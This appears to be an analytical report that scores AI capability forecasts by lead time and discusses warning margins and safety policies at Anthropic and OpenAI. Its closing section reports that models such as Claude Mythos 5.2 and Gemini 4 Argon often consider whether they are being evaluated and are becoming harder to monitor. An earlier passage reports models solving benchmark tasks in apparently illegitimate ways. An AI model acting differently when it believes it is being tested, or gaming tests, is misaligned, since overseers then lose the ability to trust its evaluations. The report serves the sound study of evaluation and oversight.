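| Benchmark | Simple agents, January 2026 | Well-tuned agents, January 2026 | Date of a high score (95% interval) |
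|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench, security tasks | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0, expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The paper also gives the two SWE-bench forecasts as 55% and 85%. The dates for SWE-bench and Cybench are for well-tuned agents.

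According to OpenAI's figures, the best score on SWE-bench Verified by February 2026 was 80.9%. A forecast of 87% for well-tuned agents was therefore about 6 points too high, and one of 85% was about 4 points too high. A forecast of no change from 62.2%, the highest score that Pimpale and colleagues mention, would have been 19 points too low. A forecast that the odds of success would keep growing as they had since the benchmark's launch would have given at least 90%, at least 9 points too high. The forecast of 87% was thus more accurate than both naive forecasts about ten months ahead, with a content of 0.89 against "no change" and at least 0.56 against constant growth in the odds. These are our calculations from a single case.

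Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for reasoning models, but this forecast was too high. Faulty tasks may explain the error, since the method assumed that a score of 100% was possible, while solving every sound task would give only about 84%.

One good forecast doesn't show that the method usually works ten months ahead, and some of the backtest's test periods lasted only two months. The Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts could provide more evidence, but a fair check needs agents set up like the ones the forecasts describe. Even then, the date when agents reach expert level on RE-Bench would be a weak test, because the forecast interval for that date is almost eight years wide.

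## How forecast errors grow with lead time

Forecasters have predicted what AI systems would be able to do by specific dates, from a few months to several years ahead. Enough time has passed to score some of these predictions, mostly those made a year or less ahead.

### The same model on newer material

Errors grew most smoothly in forecasts for models that didn't change. Thomas and colleagues used fixed models' old results to predict their scores on newer material. In the yearly data, errors grew steadily as the old results aged from one year to eight. In the monthly data, errors grew from one month to 48, with no age at which old results suddenly became useless. The largest errors grew fastest. On LiveCodeBench, errors more than doubled between one month and twelve.

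We can also roughly estimate forecast content from the study, using the average of all past results as the naive forecast. Compared with that forecast, using only the latest result cut the average error by about a fifth in the monthly data, a third in the yearly data and 45% on LiveCodeBench. If root-mean-square error fell by the same percentages, we estimate that forecast content was about 0.36, 0.56 and 0.70, respectively. In the monthly data, methods that also used the trend in past scores did even better.

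Changes in writing over time probably explain some of this drift. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year's web text and found that each model predicted text from nearby years better than text from distant ones. Predictions worsened more when the test text was newer than the training text, which is the case that matters for forecasting.

All of this concerns existing models on newer material. Errors in forecasting new models are larger, and far less regular.

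### A survey of 421 forecasters

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best AI scores on five benchmarks by the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared the predictions with the actual scores. Most of the 421 participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

OSWorld consists of 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced high scores for its o3 model around the time the survey opened, so the table uses starting scores that include o3 for benchmarks on which o3 had a score.

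| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Miss, forecast | Miss, "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 47.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the squared errors of the median forecasts add up to about 610, compared with 4,886 for a forecast of no change. By our calculation, forecast content is therefore about 0.88. It would be 0.91 with the starting scores from before o3, and 0.83 in log-odds instead of percentage points, so the figure doesn't depend much on these choices.

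Content varied widely between benchmarks. It was almost 1 on FrontierMath but only 0.40 on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high. Measured in log-odds, the SWE-bench forecast was slightly worse than a forecast of no change. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks held down SWE-bench scores, partly because 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. But OpenAI's audit found that models had solved some tasks they could hardly have solved legitimately, so a task may be faulty even if a model has solved it.

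The largest error was on Cybench, a set of security tasks. Based on the reasons given by a few dozen participants, Epoch AI suspects that some thought of the benchmark as hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. That expectation made forecasts of the published score worse, even though it wasn't a misjudgment of what AI could do.

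Four correlated results from one year are weak evidence. The same few models set most of the records, and if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four benchmarks would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones (our calculation). The participants were also unusually optimistic about the pace of AI, which would make them look skilled in a year of fast progress. However, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than the rest. The forecasts had a more mixed record on the survey's questions about risk levels and effects outside the laboratory.

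### Comparing the survey with past growth

"No change" was an easy forecast to beat in 2025. A harder comparison needs a past growth rate, which is available for SWE-bench Verified. Its best score was 33.2% in August 2024 and 71.7% after o3. If the odds of success had kept growing at that pace, the score would have passed 99% by the end of 2025, about 19 points too high. Without o3, the extrapolation starts from 55% and reaches about 95%, which is 14 points too high. The survey's median forecast had a content of 0.74 to 0.86 against these alternatives (our calculations). But four months of data are a poor basis for a growth rate, so these extrapolations were weak forecasts too.

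The survey also asked for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, giving a starting figure of $4.7 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024. Applying that growth to the survey's starting figure gives $15 billion, slightly further from actual revenue than the median forecast. But the starting figure was out of date. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, and the same growth from there gives $20.5 billion, clearly closer to actual revenue than the median forecast.

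On a logarithmic scale, the revenue forecast was more accurate than assuming no change from the survey's starting figure (content 0.88), but less accurate than extending past growth from the corrected figure (content −1.7; our calculations). Participants who knew only the old figure could not have used the better alternative. An outdated starting figure can therefore matter as much as a wrong growth rate.

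### Two earlier misses

Forecasters did much worse in 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, ran a contest in which paid forecasters predicted progress on several benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. They expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the best score was about 67%.

The MATH forecast has a content of only 0.25 against "no change" at about eleven months (our calculation). The same forecasters expected a score of 52% by 2025, when the best score on a subset of MATH was 99.2%. That four-year forecast has a content of 0.74 against "no change". It missed by more points than the one-year forecast but was more informative by this measure, because "no change" had become a much worse forecast. The 100% ceiling also limited how large the miss could be.

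Specialists don't always forecast better. Epoch AI mentions a study in which experienced forecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much AI models could help people with biological work.

### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast in January 2026 that task time horizons would grow from five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5, her starting point. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes the forecast as already "much too conservative".

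Steady growth from five hours to 24 would have put Opus 4.6 at about 6.6 hours. That path missed by 0.9 doublings and a forecast of "no change" missed by 1.3, which gives a content of about 0.56 (our calculation). The test is awkward because the very wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes 6.6 hours, so the measurement that led Cotra to abandon her forecast couldn't statistically rule it out.

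She had other reasons to change her mind. METR estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. AI agents had also completed precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

When she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, she also warned that the measure might stop making sense. Few tasks are a year long in the way that debugging one error is an hour long. A month-long software project mostly breaks down into smaller jobs, so a system that can reliably do two-week tasks might manage much bigger projects by dividing them up. A colleague of hers suggested measuring how long a team would take instead of one person. If solo time and team time diverge from here on, a forecast made in one can't be scored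 against results measured in the other.

### METR's 2025 trend and the models that followed

By spring 2025, forecasters had two growth rates to choose from. The task time horizon doubled every seven months on METR's long-run trend, but since 2024 it seemed to be doubling about every four. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, discussed both rates and treated anything between three and seven months as plausible. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

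The table extends each trend from two starting points to two later models. It uses 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and 137 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Another estimate for o3 is 92 minutes, which would lower the forecasts that start from o3 by about a sixth. We calculated all the forecasts, which are in hours.

| From | To | Months ahead | Measured | No change | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
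|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 12.0 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 9.8 |

The long-run trend beat "no change" in all four forecasts, with a combined content of 0.73. The recent trend had a content of 0.75 with the long-run trend as the naive forecast, so it passed the strict test overall, but it failed in the third row, where doubling every four months was too fast.

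Errors did not grow steadily with lead time in these forecasts. The long-run trend missed Opus 4.5 by 0.3 doublings at a lead time of seven months and Opus 4.6 by 1.5 doublings at six months. The error depended more on the target than on the lead time. Both forecasts for Opus 4.6 missed by more than one doubling, while both for Opus 4.5 missed by less than 0.6. With only two targets, one surprisingly good model can hide any relationship between error and lead time.

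The change in METR's tasks also inflates the errors for Opus 4.6. The forecasts start from values measured on the old version of the test, but Opus 4.6 was measured on the new one, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. If the six-month forecasts had started from GPT-5's higher estimate, the recent trend would have missed by 0.3 doublings instead of 0.9, and the long-run trend by 0.9 instead of 1.5 (our calculations).

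Under a stricter standard of success, neither trend is clearly more accurate. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success. Almost a year later, Opus 4.6 could do 70-minute tasks at that rate. The seven-month trend predicts 48 minutes, which is too low, and the four-month trend predicts 107, which is too high by about the same factor (our calculations). The apparent burst of progress in February 2026 was much weaker on tasks that models had to complete reliably.

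At short lead times, noise can be larger than the trend. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score of models without reasoning rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 134.3 in October, according to Epoch AI. At that pace it would have reached 137.9 by early February 2025, but it was only 135.8. The trend forecast was therefore off by 2.1 points, while a forecast of no change since October would have been off by 1.5, so content was −0.9 (our calculation). The October score alone was uncertain by about four points either way, so both errors could be noise.

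### Whether growth sped up in 2024

One good way to check for a trend break is to see which kind of curve would have predicted later models best. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors on later models, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated this. It measured errors up to 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead, and chose six months as the main test.

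Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's task time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts there and can't use outside tools, so recent training methods may have helped them less. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

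This is strong evidence of a break but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast it. No reasoning models existed in June 2024, the earliest starting point for the index, so forecasters could not have fitted a second line to them. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train on the results.

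Later analyses confirm the faster pace on METR's tasks, though they use the same data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) finds a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's 131. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, including tasks that people failed. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation.

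The time horizons themselves moved much more. An error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is five months of progress at the recent pace (our calculation). Both the horizons and the growth rate could also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

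### METR's study of Anthropic

The most important evidence of a second break came in November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

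Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR considers the true figure very uncertain and wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed.

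Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make part of its apparent speed-up a measurement error, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Under either explanation, 1.4 is the more relevant estimate for forecasting the whole field.

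Outsiders can check only part of the argument. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have resolved the question.

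The public data are also consistent with Anthropic having made one large jump with its Claude Mythos models and then continuing at the old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models fit this pattern but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. A short forum post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope also fits the data quite well.

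If a forecast misses a one-off jump, its error stays the same at every later date, but if it misses a change of slope, the error grows each month. After two years, growth at 1.9 times the old pace would be ahead of growth at 1.63 times by about six and a half months of progress at the old pace (our calculation).

The comparison period began in March 2024, six months before the first reasoning models, so the "old pace" mixes slower and faster growth. Part of the measured doubling could be the 2024 break counted a second time.

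### Whether the faster pace can last

METR found that growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

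If AI assistance is the cause, the doubled pace may not be a stable new trend. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more research work the doubling would require. Capability depends on training compute and better algorithms, so if compute growth hasn't sped up, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithms in turn depend on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in research work must be roughly the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times.

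Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that holding the pace at double now requires researchers to be about ten times as productive, and that this multiple must keep growing. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that their internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is consistent with this, though people's estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence.

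On this account, a straight line through the last year would be a poor forecast. Growth will accelerate further if AI assistance keeps improving quickly, and will slow down if the assistance levels off, even though AI is still doing a lot of the work.

Naam gives a reason to doubt that the break extends beyond benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI and Anthropic may have progressed at different rates, but METR's finding is also limited to well-specified tasks, and AI's performance on messy work could be improving differently.

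Experts had not agreed in advance that a break of this size would happen. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That forecast was close if the actual speed-up was 1.4 times, but much too low if it was 1.9 times.

### What a doubled pace does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster expects METR's task time horizon to keep doubling every 131 days, but the pace changes on the day of the forecast. The table shows our calculations of total growth by each date.

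| Lead time | Forecast at the old pace | Actual growth at 1.4 times the pace | Actual growth at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6-fold | 3.9-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 12 months | 6.9-fold | 15-fold | 48-fold |
| 24 months | 48-fold | 220-fold | about 2,300-fold |

If the pace doubles, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.6 after six months, 6.9 after a year and 48 after two years. The error in dates grows much more slowly. A milestone expected in two years arrives in one year, and a milestone expected in six months arrives in three months.

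This error lowers forecast content only a little. Measured in doublings, the old trend predicts half of the actual growth and a "no change" forecast predicts none of it, so forecast content is 0.75 at every lead time. If the pace tripled, it would still be 0.56.

If the faster growth lasts, updating the assumed pace greatly reduces the forecast error. Six months after the break, a forecaster who uses the average pace of the past year would expect growth at 1.5 times the old rate. Their forecast for a year later would be too low by a factor of 2.6, compared with 6.9 for a forecast that still uses the old pace. Relative to that forecast, the updated one has a content of 0.75. If the speed-up is a one-off jump, the forecaster who ignored it will do better.

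### Scores by lead time

The longest forecasts can't be scored yet. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on thousands of text-based work tasks. The AI success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Extending the trend gives a success rate of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. The projection extends about four years beyond data that cover little more than one year.

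The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecasts of when AI will match the best human programmers differed by more than four years, although the forecasters had largely the same evidence. Its in-house forecaster's median was December 2028, a METR employee's was October 2027, and the average of three outside forecasters was January 2032.

The last table lists the scores. The naive forecast in the middle column is "no change". In the right-hand column, it is growth at the long-run pace or, for benchmarks scored in percentages, constant growth in the odds of success. "METR, long-run" and "METR, recent" are the seven-month and four-month trends. Most entries rest on a single outcome, and several share the same outcome. We calculated all the content figures.

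| Lead time | Content against "no change" | Content against past growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 months | −0.9 (Epoch Capabilities Index, models without reasoning); 0.74 (METR, long-run) | 0.89 (METR, recent) |
| 6 months | 0.60 (METR, long-run) | 0.65 (METR, recent) |
| 7 months | 0.95 (METR, long-run) | −0.75 (METR, recent) |
| 10 months | 0.78 (METR, long-run); 0.89 (Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified) | 0.95 (METR, recent); at least 0.56 (Pimpale and colleagues) |
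| 11 to 12 months | 0.25 (MATH, 2021 contest); 0.88 (AI Digest survey, four benchmarks); 0.94 (METR, long-run, at 80% success) | 0.74 to 0.86 (AI Digest survey, SWE-bench Verified only); −0.2 (METR, recent, at 80% success) |
| 2 years | empty | empty |
| 3 years | empty | empty |
| 4 years | 0.74 (MATH, 2021 contest) | empty |

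## Whether results give enough warning of dangerous capabilities

Nearly all the forecasts that can be scored so far looked a year ahead or less. That may be enough for safety purposes, because a developer only needs to know whether a model will cross a capability threshold before stronger safeguards are ready, not what AI will be able to do in 2030.

How much warning a developer needs depends on how often it tests its models and how long its safeguards take to prepare. In the worst case, a test shows nothing worrying, a slightly better model reaches the point where preparation should begin a few days later, and nobody finds out until the next test. A result therefore has to stay informative for at least the interval between tests plus the preparation time, which comes to a year if each is six months.

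Even an informative forecast can fail to give enough warning. The 2021 forecast of about 13% on MATH had positive forecast content, but a developer who had planned new safeguards for a score of 40% would have been unprepared when the best score reached 50%. Forecast content does not measure this risk separately because it averages over errors in both directions, and a safety plan fails only when progress is faster than expected.

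### Turning warning time into a margin

A developer can gain time by starting to prepare at a warning level, a level of capability set some way below the threshold. If I is the interval between tests, P the preparation time and D the time in which capability doubles, the warning level has to be below the threshold by a factor of

margin = 2^((I + P)/D)

If I and P are each six months, the margin is about 3.3 when capability doubles every seven months and 8 when it doubles every four months.

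If the threshold is the ability to do tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours), we calculate that the warning level would be a task time horizon of about 51 hours at the slower pace and 21 hours at the faster one. Both are above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, so until METR added longer tasks in November 2026, it could not have said with any confidence whether a model had reached either level.

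The formula also assumes that the developer knows how fast capabilities are improving. If the developer plans for a doubling time of seven months and it turns out to be four, the warning period is about seven months instead of twelve. If the next test comes six months into that period, less than a month is left to prepare. If the pace doubles, as METR estimates it roughly has at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, the whole warning period can pass between two tests.

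Progress also comes in jumps. The jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about 2.5-fold, although the measurements were very uncertain. By our calculation, a jump of that size would use up three-quarters of the doublings in a 3.3-fold margin.

Finally, a test can miss abilities that a model already has. Drawing them out, which researchers call elicitation, takes good instructions, suitable tools and repeated attempts. With Pimpale and colleagues' simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked about ten months less advanced on SWE-bench Verified than the best public system using the same model. Adding ten months to I + P to allow for a gap that large raises the margin from 3.3 to 8.8 at the slower pace and from 8 to 45 at the faster one (our calculations).

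That allowance is probably too generous for a developer that tests its own models carefully. It would also trigger a warning very early. Dividing the length of a month-long task by 45 gives 3.7 hours, a level Opus 4.5 had already passed in 2025. If the tests had shown everything the model could do, the developer would have started preparing ten months sooner than necessary.

### What the companies' policies require

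Anthropic once had rules that resembled this formula. The first version of its safety policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months and a "6x scaling buffer", so that tests would give warning while models were still well short of a threshold. If the buffer is a sixfold increase in training compute, it lasts about 13 months at the current growth rate of fivefold a year, or about eight months if algorithms also become three times as efficient each year (our calculations).

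In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. The company relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

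The same review led Anthropic to lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six. It had finished one round of tests three days late and concluded that the extra time improved elicitation. With an eight-month buffer, a six-month interval leaves only two months for preparation in the worst case, but a rushed test may miss abilities and therefore need a larger allowance.

At the time of the review, October 2024, one benchmark for autonomy consisted of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Leading models then had task time horizons of under an hour. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so models went from below that range to above it in about 16 months.

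In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not, but said the assessment had to be more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later.

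The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Just before a new report comes out, the previous one could therefore describe models as they were seven months earlier. If capability doubles every four months, it would have grown 3.4-fold in that time (our calculation). To fill such gaps, Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

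The policy's rules on thresholds and risk reports give no numerical safety margin. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For automated AI research, it suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards might be sensible. Those would be warning levels in the sense used here. The policy already has two steps for biological and chemical weapons. The lower is helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher is replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

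OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last updated April 2025) also uses steps, tracking three areas of dangerous capability in which models can reach a "High" or a "Critical" level. A High rating can serve as a warning that Critical may come next, but how much warning it gives depends on how quickly models progress from High to Critical.

OpenAI's cybersecurity risk ratings rose quickly. At the start of 2025, it rated the risk "low" on an older four-step scale. Less than two years later, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. The two scales aren't equivalent, so the change in ratings doesn't measure how fast capability grew, but a safeguard that takes two years to build would have been late even if work had started at the time of the "low" rating.

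OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk also limit which dangers its tests can warn about. According to the news site The Decoder, a risk must meet five criteria, including that it can be measured. That is reasonable for a policy built on tests, but it excludes any danger that has no usable test yet.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on the pace of progress, not only on the abilities of a single model. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. To count the acceleration, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal pace. If models normally advance ninefold in a year, counting both compute and algorithms, they would have to make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold advance.

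The word "expect" matters because a change of pace takes time to show up in results. If the pace doubles overnight, an average over the past twelve months takes a year to fully reflect it, and by then the company has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace (our calculation).

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened in the past. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

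A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Waiting for observed results would have meant arguing over very small differences. In August, Anthropic had reported an acceleration factor below 2. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned against this. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that required an observed doubling could have delayed a decision for months.

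Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because its details aren't public. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. As a result, a rare chance to test a safety forecast against its outcome may be lost.

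At least some of the preparation had started early. By April 2, seven months before it declared the threshold met, Anthropic had launched ambitious security research projects, one of the measures its policy lists for this threshold. Starting them required only a judgment that the threshold might be close enough to matter, not an accurate date.

### Scoring forecasts of danger

Participants in the 2025 AI Digest survey, whose benchmark forecasts were fairly good, also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas by the end of the year. OpenAI dropped one of the areas, persuasion, from its framework in April, so only three of the questions had answers.

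The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Saying 50% every time gives 0.25. The table uses the median forecasts reported by Epoch AI.

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
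|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes | 0.12 |

By our calculation, the survey's Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. A forecaster who was certain that no level would change would have scored 1, which is far worse.

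Three questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. If participants had said 32% instead of 30% on biological and similar risks, they would have scored better than a constant forecast of 50%. If their probabilities were exactly right and the three outcomes were independent, there would still have been about a 12% chance of all three levels rising (our calculations).

The reasons for the largest miss are more informative than the score. According to Epoch AI, many participants argued that a model would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, and they seem to have been right. But a model could also reach OpenAI's "high" level by giving meaningfully better help to someone with only basic training. Participants didn't expect that either, but GPT-5.2 seems to have done it. As with Cybench, some may also have expected OpenAI to withhold an unwelcome result.

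Specialists have also made the dangerous mistake of underestimating AI capabilities. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found that experts had underestimated AI performance in virology.

However, a probability doesn't have to be accurate to justify preparing. If being caught unprepared would be ten times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, a developer should prepare whenever the probability is above 10%. All three of the survey's forecasts were well above that. Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about governments, which already plan for attacks and wars they consider unlikely. They recommend using AI forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of arguing over exact probabilities.

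This works for safeguards that impose a small burden compared with the harm they prevent. It is less helpful for more burdensome ones, such as delaying a model for six months, where the decision may depend on whether the true probability is 10% or 40%.

### From test scores to real danger

The same people forecast benchmark scores much more accurately than risk levels. One likely reason is that a benchmark score follows from fixed tasks and a scoring rule, while a risk level depends on what people could do with a model in the real world. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, for example, depends on whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few leading specialists. No laboratory can safely test this from beginning to end, so testers rely on substitutes such as questions about laboratory methods.

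Better forecasts of scores can't remove the uncertainty about which scores indicate danger. Suppose a forecaster could predict the task time horizon perfectly, but knew the horizon at which a model becomes dangerous only to within a factor of ten either way. If the horizon doubled every four months, the date of danger would be uncertain by 13 months in each direction. If it doubled every seven months, the date would be uncertain by almost two years in each direction (our calculations).

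Developers' own judgments reflect this uncertainty. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concludes that the model can meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of replacing rare experts. Forecasting when a later model will cross that higher threshold is more uncertain than judging an existing model, because the later model's scores are also uncertain.

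Tests are most convincing when models fail them, because a model that can't do the easier parts of a dangerous project almost certainly can't do the whole project. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, since the remaining parts may be harder or may depend on physical skills that the test leaves out. As models begin to pass, developers therefore lose the evidence that the models are safe before they have good evidence that they are dangerous. OpenAI was in this position when it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities.

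A saturated test therefore does give a warning, but it doesn't show whether the model is far below the threshold, just short of it or already past it.

When tests can no longer set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, evaluators have to rely on other evidence, including the capability trend. Safety judgments then depend more on extrapolation, when there is the least new data to check it against. METR's hardest tasks could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5 in June. METR noted that the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and that Anthropic had supplied some supporting evidence. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

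### Models that recognize tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which is becoming harder to assume. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published findings on December 2, 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of the runs in one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. AISI concludes in its own summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

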